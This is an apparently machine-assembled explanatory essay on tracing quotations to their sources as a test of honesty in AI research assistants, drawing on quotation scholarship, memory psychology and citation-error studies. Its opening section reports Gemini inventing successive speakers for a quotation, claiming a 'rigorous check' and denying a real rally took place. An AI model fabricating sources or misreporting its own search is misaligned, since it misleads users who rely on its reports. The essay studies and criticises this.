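# Tracing quotations and claims to their sources as a test of honesty in AI research assistants

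## What is provenance tracing, and why does it test honesty?

Provenance tracing means finding where a quotation or claim first appeared and how it spread. Librarians, fact-checkers and scholars do it by hand. Many people now ask an AI assistant to do it. An AI assistant is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce more text. A successful trace ends in an attribution, which is a statement that a particular person or work is the source of the words or claim. A misattribution credits real words or a real finding to the wrong person or work. An assistant can produce a believable misattribution in a second, and the person who asked may need an afternoon to discover the error.

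In *Adventures With AI*, Wiener (2026) described in detail one attempt to trace a quotation. Jon Wiener, a contributing editor of the American magazine *The Nation*, had saved a passage that began "Minnesota shifted the political landscape in unfathomable ways" but forgotten to note the source. He thought it was about the protests that pushed the federal immigration agency ICE out of Minneapolis in February 2026. He asked Google's Gemini who had said it.

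Gemini named Bruce Springsteen, speaking at the "No Kings" rally in St. Paul that March. Wiener went back to the video and did not find the quotation. Gemini withdrew the name and offered Senator Bernie Sanders, with an explanation of why Sanders had made the remark. That was also wrong. Gemini then named the writer Naomi Klein, who had not been in St. Paul, and after her Ezra Levin, co-executive director of Indivisible, the group that led the rallies. When Wiener asked for the source, Gemini withdrew Levin's name. When he doubted that the words came from the rally at all, Gemini went back to Klein and placed her at a benefit connected with an older pipeline protest. Wiener asked for the source again. Gemini said that after "a rigorous check" no such quotation existed from Klein, Springsteen or Sanders. It also said that the St. Paul rally with Springsteen had never happened, although two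 hundred thousand people had attended it.

Wiener then tried two free assistants. Microsoft's Copilot answered that there was "no record anywhere" of the sentence or anything close to it. Anthropic's Claude answered that it could not find the quotation and suggested possible reasons. Someone might have misattributed the words or paraphrased them from memory. The words might have come from a speech, a newsletter or social media, which are harder to trace. An AI tool might also have invented them, and people then passed them on. Wiener liked Claude's answer best.

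His article never identifies the true source. It covers only one quotation and does not name the model versions, so it cannot be used to rank the three products, and newer models have come out since. It is still useful because the assistants committed themselves to very different claims in their replies.

### Four possible answers

A person who asks for a source can get the right source, a wrong source, "I found none" or "none exists", and Wiener got all of these except the right source.

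"I found none" is an abstention, meaning that the assistant declines to name a source. It describes a search, and anyone who can see the record of that search can confirm it. "None exists" is a claim about every speech, post, newsletter and recording in the world, including those that no search engine has indexed and those that contain the sentence in slightly different words. In this case the claim was almost certainly false, because Wiener had saved the passage from somewhere.

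Some simple arithmetic shows how large the gap is. Let *p* be the chance, before any search, that a source exists, and *d* the chance that the search would find it if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that a source exists is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 90 per cent, since people who ask about a quotation have usually met it somewhere, and that *d* is 60 per cent. The failed search then lowers the chance that a source exists from 90 to about 78 per cent. For the chance to fall to 5 per cent, the search would have to find an existing source more than 99 times in 100. A search of the open web for a recent political remark is far less reliable than that, but a search of one complete, digitised book may be reliable enough that it can be reasonable to say "this sentence is not in the book" without qualification.

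Claude's answer also had a flaw by this standard. It reported that it had found nothing, but then said that the wording appeared in none of the major sources on the Minnesota events. That is a claim about the sources, and it is justified only if the search covered them.

Readers can also conclude on their own that something does not exist when an assistant says only that it could not find it. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) describes a scientist who asks a model whether a result is already known, hears that the model could not find it, and announces the result as new. Mossel argues that this can happen but does not measure how often it does. The risk is still a reason for an assistant that finds nothing to say where it looked.

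### What one can ask for, and what can be wrong with a citation

"Where does this come from?" can mean several things. Wiener asked only for a speaker. He could have asked for the work, meaning the particular speech, article or post. He could also have asked for the exact passage, with the wording and a page number or time stamp, so that he could see the words in context. The most demanding request is for the earliest known appearance, which is the oldest dated text found so far that contains the words or a close variant. An honest answer to this request is always provisional, because someone may later find an older text.

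The same goes for claims. A person who wants the source of a statistic may be content with a newspaper that printed it, or may want the survey that produced it. Matching the wording helps less with claims than with quotations, because writers tend to rephrase a finding when they repeat it.

A citation can fail in at least four ways, listed here roughly in order of how much work it takes to notice:

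- The source does not exist. A catalogue search or a dead link often gives this away, although a missing catalogue entry runs into the problem of failed searches described above.
- The source exists but is irrelevant. A glance at the abstract or the headline is usually enough.
- The source is on the right subject but does not support the claim. Somebody has to read it, and sometimes read it closely.
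- The source supports the claim but is not the original. A book of quotations may print the sentence under the right name and still be a century younger than the speech. To notice this, the reader has to do some tracing of their own.

A check that compares a sentence with the page it cites easily misses the last failure, since the page does contain the words. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for recording what AI agents do, notes that research on attribution links claims to supporting sources but usually takes each source as given. That is enough for many purposes, but tracing has to examine the source's standing as well as whether it supports the claim.

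Fabrication here means giving a source, passage or link that does not exist, or naming a real source without evidence that the material came from it. Gemini did the second when it named Springsteen. He and the rally are real, but Gemini had no evidence connecting him with the sentence.

### Answers from memory and answers from search

During training, the developer's software shows a language model enormous amounts of text and adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers so that the model gets better at predicting each next token, a word or piece of a word. The trained model consists of these numbers and has no library of documents to open, although models can reproduce some passages from training word for word.

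When a model answers without searching, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Once a reply has begun "That quote was spoken by", a name has to follow, and the name of someone prominent at a Minnesota protest fits well. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and none of these represents whether that person said the words. Developers train a model further to make "I don't know" the more likely continuation where its knowledge is thin, with mixed success. When Wiener asked Claude why assistants make things up, Claude replied that a model lacking knowledge carries on in a confident tone instead of saying "I don't know". That is too sweeping, since Claude had just told him that it could not find his quotation.

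Models can answer some questions from memory. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the company's public rulebook for its models. An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that a standard formula computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may well recall it, and OpenAI accepts an answer that does. For the hash of "gremlin", OpenAI wants the model to admit that it isn't sure and to recommend a tool that computes hashes. One of the bad answers in the example gives the hash of "hello" as the hash of "gremlin", so the string has the right form but belongs to a different word. Attributions are similar. A famous line has appeared next to its author's name thousands of times, while a sentence from a recent newsletter may have appeared once, or only after training ended.

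Even when a model has learned the right text, it may be unable to identify its source. According to Mossel, current models keep no mapping from the text they generate back to the documents behind it. A model that supplies a reference from memory therefore generates it in the same way as the sentence it is meant to support.

When an assistant can search, it sends a query to a search engine and places the resulting pages or extracts in the model's input, so the model can use that text in its answer and add links for the reader to open. But the model still writes the sentence that attributes a claim to a page, and that attribution can be wrong. Gemini's first reply to Wiener may be an example. It correctly said that Springsteen had headlined a rally only days earlier, which suggests that search supplied the event and the model then invented the link between the event and the quotation, though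 Wiener's article does not settle whether this happened. In larger tests, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism found in 2025 that chatbots with search often misidentified the news articles from which its staff had taken excerpts.

### Being right and being honest

An answer is accurate if it matches the world, while its honesty, as far as a test can measure it, depends on whether it reflects the grounds the assistant has for it, so an answer can easily have one quality without the other.

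If Gemini's fifth attempt had happened to be correct, Wiener would have had his source, but the reply would still have presented a guess as knowledge. Nothing would have protected the next person to ask a similar question from a wrong guess presented the same way. An assistant that searches well, finds nothing and says so has been honest even though it failed at the task. An assistant can also be honest and wrong, for example when it finds a respectable reference book that credits the wrong author and tells the user that its answer rests on that book.

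Scoring only the final name misses all of this. Wang and colleagues note more generally that one cannot tell from a correct answer which evidence supported it, and they distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from material that merely influenced it. A page about the St. Paul rally could well have influenced Gemini's answer, but it did not support the claim that Springsteen spoke those words.

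One objection is that "honesty" is the wrong word for a machine. A person lies by asserting what they believe to be false, and it is hard to establish what a language model believes, or whether it believes anything. Source-finding avoids part of this difficulty because much of what an assistant reports about its own work leaves a record. Whatever the model believes, a log of queries and retrieved documents can show whether it ran a search, whether it opened the page, and whether the quoted words appear there. Wiener had no such log, so he could not tell whether the "rigorous check" had taken place. He could see only that its result included a plain falsehood about the rally.

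A test should also examine the assistant's confidence. An assistant is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it marks twenty attributions as 80 per cent certain, about sixteen of them should be correct. Judging calibration takes many answers, because even a well-calibrated assistant will be wrong about one time in five when it states 80 per cent confidence. The test has to count correct answers as well as measure calibration, because an assistant that abstained on every question would never mislead anyone about a source but would be useless. The incentive to guess is at least as strong as the incentive to abstain, because common ways of scoring models give some chance of credit for a guess but none for abstaining.

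### What the developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published standards that apply to how AI research assistants handle sources. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, says Claude should be "calibrated". It should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge where relevant, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The document also treats a deliberately vague answer, given to avoid controversy or to placate someone, as a breach of honesty. It rules out false impressions created by technically true statements or misleading implication, which seems to cover a genuine link placed after a sentence that the linked page does not support.

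OpenAI's 2025 rules ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In Wiener's case, Claude's "not able to find" would rank in the middle and Gemini's string of names last. Copilot's "no record anywhere" would also rank last if a record existed, though it looks cautious. A guess marked as a guess ranks above no answer if it is right and below it if it is wrong, so an assistant deciding whether to offer a tentative name needs some sense of how likely it is to be right. OpenAI preferred that the assistant express that likelihood in ordinary phrases such as "I think" and give percentages only on request.

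OpenAI published an updated Model Spec on 29 October 2026. One of its five core values is now honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as truthfulness about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new Spec with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

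These are statements of intent. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new rules. The later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s on OpenAI's own tests of compliance with the Model Spec, but that figure covers the whole rulebook and is weak evidence of how often a model invents a source.

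## How do people come to credit the wrong source?

People credited famous figures with other people's words long before chatbots existed. These mistakes affect AI assistants, which learn from and search the books and web pages that contain them.

### Famous names attract quotations

Nigel Rees, a British editor of quotation books, coined the term "Churchillian drift". In a 2009 *Forbes* article, the source of the definition in A Way with Words' *Churchillian Drift*, he wrote that "the actual originator of a quotation is often elbowed to one side" and that someone more famous takes the credit. In *You can quote them*, Fred Shapiro, the Yale law librarian who edits the *Yale Book of Quotations*, calls these more famous people "quotation magnets". His two main political examples are the British prime ministers Winston Churchill and Benjamin Disraeli.

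Disraeli, who died in 1881, often gets the credit for "lies, damned lies, and statistics". Shapiro traced that attribution back to 1895. Stephen Goranson found four uses from 1891 that include the word "statistics". None of them mentions Disraeli, and two name Charles Dilke, a politician few people now remember. Mark Twain helped spread the attribution to Disraeli, the more famous man, by repeating it in his autobiography in 1906.

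In the best-known Churchill example, Nancy Astor, a fellow member of Parliament, tells him that if she were his wife she would put poison in his coffee, and he replies that if he were her husband he would drink it. O'Toole (2014), in *If you were my husband I'd give you poison!*, gives 18 November 1899 as the joke's earliest known appearance, and Professor Buzzkill's *Quote or No Quote 1* identifies the newspaper as the *Oswego Daily Times*. Popik, in *If you were my husband, I'd poison your coffee*, found newspapers from 1900 that credited two American humorists. Beach Combing (2018), in *If I Were Your Husband I Would Drink It*, dates when Churchill, and later Astor, entered the story.

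| Date | Where the joke appears | Who speaks |
|---|---|---|
| November 1899 | American newspapers | A woman and a man with a cigar, both unnamed |
| 1900 | American newspapers | Credited to Marshall P. Wilder or De Wolf Hopper |
| 1902 | *Captain Molly*, a New York play | The characters Bunner and Molly |
| 1949 | Earliest known link with Churchill | Churchill |
| 1952 | Consuelo Vanderbilt Balsan's memoirs | Astor and Churchill |

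In November 1899 Churchill was 24 and Astor was 20. The coffee was a later addition too, according to Popik. Yet the *Oxford Dictionary of Quotations* printed the exchange in 2004 and cited Balsan's memoirs for it, as Bapopik (2005) pointed out in *Churchill & Mrs. Astor repartee*, a post to a mailing list for students of American English. The citation was genuine and readers could check it, but the memoirs appeared half a century after the joke, and a research assistant on the official Churchill biography had called the anecdote false in 1971.

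A correction can also be wrong. Richard Langworth, in *Churchillian (or Yogi Berra) Drift*, thinks that Churchill's friend F. E. Smith, Lord Birkenhead, most likely made the retort. The International Churchill Society repeats this, citing Langworth's view that Smith was quicker with a comeback. Neither gives a dated record of Smith saying it. If he did, he was repeating an old joke. The argument for crediting him is that he was the sort of man who would have said it, and people credited Churchill for the same reason. The Society warns that people credit Churchill with lines that "sound too good to be by anyone else".

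Geary adds, in *What is Churchillian Drift?*, that people misattribute aphorisms only to those who are already good at coining them. This helps explain why the errors last. Churchill and Twain did say many clever things, so each misattribution is plausible, and readers see nothing in the wording that would make them check it.

### Ten ways to acquire the wrong author

In *Hemingway Didn't Say That*, Garson O'Toole describes ten ways a quotation can get the wrong wording or the wrong author. O'Toole is the pen name of Gregory F. Sullivan, a former computer science researcher who runs the website Quote Investigator. The Qatar Tribune lists the ten ways and traces one quotation through several of them.

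In the 1954 film *The Country Girl*, Bing Crosby's character says, "Just about anybody can face a crisis. It's that everyday living that's rough." George Seaton adapted the screenplay from a play by Clifford Odets. A 1971 theatre textbook quoted the line as "Any idiot can face a crisis", followed by a remark on how day-to-day living wears you out. The textbook named Odets as the screenwriter and called him America's chief heir to the tradition of Anton Chekhov. By 1981 somebody had credited the line to Chekhov.

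O'Toole suggests two explanations for the last step. In "textual proximity", a careless reader sees a famous name printed near the words and credits that person with them. In "ventriloquy", a remark about a writer's work seems so apt that readers take it for the writer's own. Two more of his mechanisms fit the earlier steps. "Synthesis and streamlining" is the gradual simplifying of a quotation, which here produced a punchier sentence than the one Crosby spoke. "Real-world proximity" means crediting somebody who had a real connection with the true author, as Odets had with Seaton.

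O'Toole described a purer example of ventriloquy in an MPR News interview, *'Hemingway didn't say that' (and neither did Twain or Kafka)*. In her introduction to a collection of Franz Kafka's stories, the novelist Anne Rice put into words what she took to be his attitude to writing: "Don't bend; don't water it down". Readers began to circulate the passage as Kafka's.

Langworth's article on drift seems to contain another case of real-world proximity. It attributes several lightly trimmed sentences from Geary's essay to Manfred Weidhorn, the professor who had drawn Langworth's attention to the subject. Weidhorn had probably just passed them on. The passage also leaves open whether Benjamin Franklin coined "Neither a borrower nor a lender be", a line Polonius speaks in *Hamlet*.

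The other six mechanisms need less explanation:

- **Similar names.** People credit someone whose name resembles the true author's. England had two well-known writers called Samuel Butler, for instance, and a line by one can easily end up under the other.
- **Proverbial wisdom.** Nobody knows the source, so the sentence becomes a proverb. One example is the saying that the Earth is a loan from our children and not an inheritance from our ancestors, which people call a Native American proverb or an Amish saying. The earliest evidence O'Toole found leads to the American writer and activist Wendell Berry.
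- **Historical fiction.** A screenwriter gives a line to an actor playing Lincoln, say, and viewers remember it as Lincoln's.
- **Capture.** A famous person repeats somebody else's words and gets the credit. Lincoln took "A house divided against itself cannot stand" from the Bible, though the Bible is hardly the obscure victim that O'Toole has in mind.
- **Host.** Some people attract quotations simply by being famous. Twain and Albert Einstein are O'Toole's examples, and Ernest Hemingway, to whom many people credit a six-word story about baby shoes, is another.
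- **Concoction.** Somebody makes the quotation up, on purpose or not. A reader's comment under Langworth's article claims, without evidence, that the baseball player Joe Garagiola invented most of Yogi Berra's sayings to amuse dinner audiences.

O'Toole told MPR News that a joke comes to be credited to Twain when one person calls it "Twain-like" and the next says it is from Twain. This can happen without either of them lying. The storyteller also gains from the change, because an audience that hears Twain's name is ready to laugh.

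These mechanisms are reconstructions, because O'Toole usually has two dated texts and has to infer what happened between them. For Chekhov, he could not decide between two explanations. The list is a good guide to where an error may have entered, but not to how common each kind of error is.

### Remembering the words and losing the source

Some of these errors begin in one person's memory. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) proposed a framework that psychologists now widely use to explain them. Source monitoring is how people decide where a memory came from. An encyclopedia entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, gives everyday examples, such as deciding whether you took your medicine or only thought about taking it, and whether you read a story in a tabloid or a news magazine.

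On this account, people often have to work out the source from whatever else they remember. Remembering sights and sounds suggests that an event really happened, and remembering mental effort suggests that the idea was their own. When such clues are weak, people rely on what seems likely.

An experiment in *Source memory for advertisements* shows this last step. Participants saw statements labelled as coming from either advertising or a trustworthy source, and later had to recall each statement's source. The researchers arranged the material so that a statement's credibility gave no clue to its source. Participants remembered the labels to some extent, but they also tended to attribute the less believable statements to advertising, even when those statements had come from the trustworthy source.

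The researchers measured each influence with partial eta squared, the share of the variation in answers that one factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. It was 0.59 for the true label and 0.41 for credibility, so a clue that was uninformative by design had an effect not far short of the real one. Credibility also mattered more for the trustworthy statements (0.46) than for the advertisements (0.27). Someone who remembers a good retort but not where they heard it may well credit it to Churchill in the same way.

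People can also forget that an idea had another source, which psychologists call unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy of Southern Methodist University (SMU) in Dallas published the classic experiment in 1989. Participants sat in groups of four and took turns naming sports, musical instruments, clothes and four-legged animals until each had given four examples in every category. They then tried to write down their own examples, and after that four new ones per category. SMU's *Wall Street Journal* news item includes a description of the experiment by the writer Adam Grant.

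In one study, three-quarters of the participants listed at least one of someone else's items as their own. When they had to think of new items, about 70 per cent repeated one that another group member had already given, while only 8 per cent repeated one of their own. The Marginalian (2014) quotes nearly identical figures from the psychologist Ronald Kellogg. But Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) reports that participants claimed other people's ideas in only 3 to 9 per cent of cases.

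The figures are compatible, because one set counts people and the other counts answers. A participant gave sixteen answers in each task. If each answer had an 8 per cent chance of being somebody else's, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one such error would be

1 − 0.92<sup>16</sup> ≈ 74 per cent.

Most people made the mistake at least once, but most of their answers did not contain it. Quoting only the 75 per cent makes their memory seem much worse than it was.

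Brown and Murphy's method may also have inflated the errors. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) note in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* that participants had to fill every line, so a person who remembered only three of their own examples had to write something for the fourth. Some may have written items they knew were not theirs.

Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, avoided this problem by allowing blanks and telling participants not to guess. Groups of four students thought of unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. They then worked on some of the ideas, either by imagining them or by writing down three improvements to each. A week later, 27 of the students came back and tried to recall their own ideas. They wrongly claimed an average of 0.26 ideas out of the twelve by other people that had received no further work, and about 1.4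 out of the twelve by other people that they had improved. Imagining other people's ideas had no reliable effect on how many they claimed.

Perfect and Stark explain this through source monitoring. Improving an idea takes the same sort of effort as inventing one, and the student later mistakes the memory of that effort for evidence of having invented the idea. It made no difference whether students had improved the ideas for their own use or for an older person's, which counts against the theory that making an idea personally relevant leads people to steal it. Writers who polish a borrowed sentence could easily make the same error, although the experiment did not test sentences.

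Another reason vanity is an incomplete explanation is that people also credit others with their own ideas. Hollins and colleagues had people work in pairs and asked some of them to recall their partner's ideas instead of their own. Participants put their own ideas on the partner's list more often than they put the partner's ideas on their own list.

Anne Rice seems to have accidentally credited her own work to someone else. Hollins and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reported case of an artist or writer doing this. Rice posted the "Don't bend" passage on Facebook and named Kafka as its author. When O'Toole wrote to her, she looked into it and replied that the words were hers, linking to O'Toole's own website as evidence. She had written them more than a decade earlier.

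### How often scholarly references fail

Scholars can consult the printed source instead of relying on memory, yet they, too, often cite sources that do not support their statements. Researchers who study this call it a "quotation error". The term covers paraphrases as well as direct quotations, but not slips such as a misspelt author's name or a wrong page number.

*Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies, covering 32,074 quotations, in which researchers had looked up the sources cited in medical articles. An estimated 16.9 per cent of the quotations were wrong (95 per cent confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0). Major errors, where the source did not agree with the claim at all, made up 8.0 per cent, and minor errors, such as a factual slip that left the claim standing, made up 7.8 per cent. Both figures must be shares of all the quotations checked, since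 they add up to nearly 16.9 per cent, although the paper introduces the 8.0 per cent with the words "Of these", which could be read as a share of the errors. At a major error rate of 8.0 per cent, an article with 50 references has about four that are seriously wrong.

Error rates differ widely between studies. Jergas and Baethge's earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), pooled 28 studies with total error rates from 6.7 to 83 per cent. The I² was 97 per cent, which means that sampling chance could explain almost none of the variation. Heterogeneity was also high in the 2025 analysis, and neither the medical specialty nor the risk of bias explained it. The confidence interval of 14 to 20 per cent describes the uncertainty in the average, so a reader should not expect the next journal checked to fall within it.

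Some of the variation comes from judgement. In one study in the 2015 review, two raters who checked the same references agreed poorly on minor errors, with a kappa of 0.26 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Researchers also had to decide how strict to be. If an article states that psychiatrists have long debated a question and cites two papers from the debate, a strict checker would want a source stating that the debate has been long. Jergas and Baethge accepted such references as correct, and as far as they could tell, so did most of the other researchers.

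Studies also differed in how they treated indirect references, which cite a review or some other later work instead of the original research. Some counted these as minor errors. Excluding them, where the studies allowed it, lowered the 2015 estimate from 25.4 to 21.5 per cent. Someone tracing a claim through an indirect reference still has to find the original research.

The headline error rate fell from 25.4 per cent in the 2015 review to 16.9 per cent in the 2025 review. Baethge and Jergas tested for a trend over time and found none in the last decade, either for all errors or for major ones. The drop is more likely to have arisen because the two reviews pooled different sets of studies. Their results apply only to medicine, and they show how often references fail but not how the failures came about.

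### What copied misprints reveal

One reason people credit the wrong source is that they copy references from other people's lists. Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury, two engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, found a way to study this copying. Their 2002 paper, *Read before you cite!*, examined citations to a 1973 physics paper by J. M. Kosterlitz and D. J. Thouless. A citation database held about 4,300 of them. In 196 the volume, page or year was wrong, but there were only 45 distinct misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

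If each distinct misprint had one originator, the other 151 of the 196 misprinted citations (77 per cent) repeated an existing mistake. Simkin and Roychowdhury argued that so many authors could hardly have made identical slips by accident, and must have copied the reference.

The original calculation overstated how unlikely an accidental match is. It put the chance of repeating a one-digit error in a four-digit page number by accident at one in 10,000, but only 36 such errors are possible, since each of the four digits can change to nine others. The evidence for copying still holds at the later estimate of one in fifty, because only about 4 of the 196 misprints should then have matched the most popular one by chance, and 78 did.

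To get from misprints to all citations, they built a simple model. Each new author finds the reference in some paper that already cites the original. With probability *R* the author takes the details from the original, and otherwise copies them from the citing paper. Either way, the author makes a new misprint with probability *M*. Let *N* be the number of citations so far and *T* the number with misprints. The expected number of misprinted citations that one more author adds is then

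*M* + (1 − *R*)(1 − *M*) × *T*/*N*.

The first term stands for new misprints and the second for old ones copied faithfully. After many citations the share *T*/*N* settles down, and each new citation adds misprints at that same rate. Setting the expression equal to *T*/*N* gives

*T*/*N* = *M* / (*R* + *M* − *MR*).

The number of distinct misprints, *D*, should be about *N* × *M*, so *M* is 45/4,300, or about 1 per cent. Substituting this and solving for *R* gives

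*R* = (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*) = (45/196) × (4,104/4,255) ≈ 0.22.

This is close to the simple ratio of 45 to 196, which is 0.23. Simkin and Roychowdhury then corrected for the early years, when there were few misprints to copy. Later authors must have copied more often to bring the total to 196, so the estimate falls to 0.17. These three figures are the basis of the original claim that only about 20 per cent of citers had read the paper.

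In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) extended the analysis to twelve well-known physics papers. The formula gave values of *R* from 11 to 58 per cent. When they assumed a single value for all twelve and simulated the citation process, the median estimate was 18 per cent, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value was below 34 per cent. The differences between papers were no larger than chance would produce if *R* were 20 per cent for all of them.

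### Copying is not proof of not reading

*Sloppy Science*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), objected that the argument confuses reading a paper with looking up its details. A scientist may read a paper one day and look up its details somewhere else on another. The blogger had often done so, and any typing errors picked up that way would not show whether the paper had been read.

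Simkin and Roychowdhury had anticipated the objection that someone who copies a reference may still have read the paper. They argued that before the internet, copying details from a reference list took about as much effort as copying them from the original, so a person who had the original had little reason to use the list. But this assumes that the person still has the original when writing the references, and someone who read it in a library months earlier may not. In 2011 they conceded that nobody could rigorously prove that a copier had not read the paper, but they said that this was the simplest assumption.

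People can copy an error from a passage they have read, so a copied error is not a reliable sign that they skipped the source. Mindwise's *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard*, a post on a Groningen psychology blog, describes a test of statistical understanding that Michael Oakes published in 1986. The test compares two groups of 20 people and gives the degrees of freedom, a number that follows from the group sizes, as 18 instead of 38. At least four later publications reproduced the test almost word for word, including the error. The writers had plainly read the passage, since they were using it to examine other people's grasp of statistics.

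The original paper also used the word "read" in an unusual sense. Simkin and Roychowdhury counted anyone who had taken the bibliographic details from a trusted source, such as a well-kept database, as a reader. A person could therefore be a "reader" without opening the paper, and someone who had studied it closely but copied the reference would be a "non-reader". The estimate of 20 per cent therefore measures where people got their bibliographic details. Mindwise cites more direct evidence on reading, a survey in which more than three-quarters of authors admitted to having read only parts of papers they cited, though that may be enough for some citations.

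The finding about copying holds up much better. Simkin and Roychowdhury checked whether the same people had repeated their own misprints in later articles. Allowing for shared authors lowered the share of copied misprints from 77 to 71 per cent. They also compared 88 of the misprints with the articles themselves and found that 16 were errors in the database. Such errors add some noise but cannot easily explain why one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

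The pattern extends beyond one famous paper. In a dataset covering two decades of the journal *Physical Review D*, they found 17,382 misprinted citations but only 5,735 distinct misprints. By the same subtraction, about two-thirds were repeats.

Copying can also change the words of a quotation. *Theory of citing* describes a check by two other researchers, Hoerman and Nowicke, on a passage by the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset that the sociologists Cole and Cole had quoted with three distortions. Hoerman and Nowicke found seven papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the same passage, and six of them repeated all three distortions. The sample is small, but six authors who had checked Ortega's book are unlikely to have made the same three changes.

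Seventy-eight articles with the same wrong page number are little more evidence for it than one article. The same is true of seventy-eight websites that credit Churchill with a joke, if they copied the attribution from one another. This is circular reporting, in which many texts seem to confirm one another but all go back to one source. Counting them shows how far the attribution has spread, but a person tracing it still has to find out who made it first and on what evidence.

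### A reference to an article that never existed

Copying can even spread a reference to an article that does not exist. The publisher Elsevier made up the title "The art of writing a scientific article" for its guide for authors, to show how a reference should look. The article's listed authors and journal do not exist either. Mindwise reports that the article had gathered about 400 citations by late 2019.

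Some authors may have left Elsevier's sample reference in their lists by mistake, and others may have copied it from those lists because its title suited a sentence about scientific writing. Mindwise does not establish how many authors did each. The reference was correctly formatted, down to the punctuation, because Elsevier had designed it as a formatting example. Human authors were publishing this fabricated reference before AI models began producing such references in quantity, and anyone who tried to open the article would have found that it did not exist.

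## How does a careful person trace a quotation?

Tracing a quotation mostly means opening the sources that other people only cite, and working back to the oldest. Searchable text has made this much quicker. In the early 1990s, a researcher for the *Oxford Dictionary of Quotations* went through Thomas Jefferson's writings page by page, looking for a line about the advantage of staying "cool and unruffled", but missed it. Oxford University Press' *Fake facts and favourite sayings* recounts that an online text search later led straight to the letter. One quotation may still take many hours, according to Quote Investigator's *About* page, and O'Toole has more than four thousand partial investigations on file.

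### From the wording to the earliest date

A careful person starts by writing down the wording and any variants, because people trim and sharpen quotations as they repeat them. In a worked example from the University of Maryland, a search for the exact wording of a line containing "noblest search" found nothing. Searching for a distinctive fragment worked better and led to an article by Lyndon B. Johnson in the *Des Moines Sunday Register* of 26 April 1964. O'Toole had already given that citation, but the writer looked up the scanned page anyway.

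The researcher then chooses which archive to search. Sara Bader, who founded the quotation site Quotenik, starts with Google Books, as she explains in CMOS Shop Talk's *Quotenik founder Sara Bader talks about quotes* (2013). If Google shows only a snippet of the page, she tries Amazon, and if that fails she borrows the book from a library. Quote Investigator's *Resources* page lists newspaper databases such as Newspapers.com, GenealogyBank and ProQuest, many of which charge for access. It also warns readers never to verify a quotation on BrainyQuote or Goodreads, which typically give no citations.

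The tracer sorts the hits by date, oldest first, and checks an image of each page to confirm the wording and date. A magazine's cover date can be later than the day it went on sale. The January 1957 *Reader's Digest* credited Allen Saunders with "Life is what happens to us while we are making other plans". In 2023 a researcher at the fact-checking site Snopes found the line, without Saunders's name, in the *Stockton Record* of 18 December 1956. O'Toole (2023), in *Quote Update*, still treats the magazine as the earliest source, because it was on sale at least two weeks before its cover date and the newspaper column collected humour from other publications. He calls this a conjecture, and the timing is tight, since two weeks before 1 January is 18 December. Both texts name Publishers Syndicate, so the newspaper could instead have taken the line from the syndicate.

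Reading the surrounding text shows whether the writer claims the words or is quoting someone else. Plato was openly quoting the playwright Euripides when he wrote "At the touch of love, everyone becomes a poet" in the *Symposium*. Theodore Roosevelt gets credit for words that belong to Squire Bill Widener. Brewton, in *Squire Bill Widener vs. Theodore Roosevelt*, blames this partly on quotation hunters who assume an author originated everything in a book.

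A careful person also searches the supposed author's own works. MacZura, in *Hemingway Didn't Say That*, describes doing this as an intern at the Hemingway Letters Project, after her supervisor, Verna Kale, noticed a doubtful quotation on the Hemingway Society's website. MacZura checked 22 possible replacements against published and archival sources and could attribute only 11 to Hemingway. The rest were by someone else or impossible to authenticate, and some of the genuine ones contained transcription errors.

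The tracer can then report the earliest known appearance of the quotation and how they checked it. O'Toole ends each citation with a note. "Verified with hardcopy" means he obtained the book or periodical itself, while the name of a database means he checked the citation there.

### The six-word story

According to a popular legend, Ernest Hemingway bet other writers that he could write a complete story in six words, and won with "For sale: baby shoes, never worn." O'Toole published his investigation on 28 January 2013. *Did Hemingway Really Write His Famous Six-Word Story?* (Haglund, 2013) summarized the findings in *Slate* three days later. The oldest relevant advertisement found by then was from 1921, and a magazine article from 1917 seemed possibly related. The earliest known link to Hemingway was from 1991, thirty years after his death.

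The 1921 item offers a carriage that nobody has "used" instead of shoes that nobody has "worn", so a search for the famous wording would have missed it. The critic Ben Yagoda could not work out how O'Toole found the item. His review of O'Toole's book appears in Language Hat's *The Truth Behind Familiar Quotations*.

A correspondent called Hugo looked for such texts by searching Chronicling America, a free newspaper archive, for pages where the words "for", "sale", "baby" and "never" occur within ten words of each other. He found many advertisements for unused baby carriages, including one from 1889, and a 1910 article from Spokane, Washington. He posted his results to the American Dialect Society's mailing list on 1 February. Two days later, O'Toole (2013) replied in *Flash fiction* that he had added the Spokane article to his website.

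His query could not have found the 1917 article, which contains the phrase "little shoes, never worn" but offers nothing for sale, so finding it takes a separate search.

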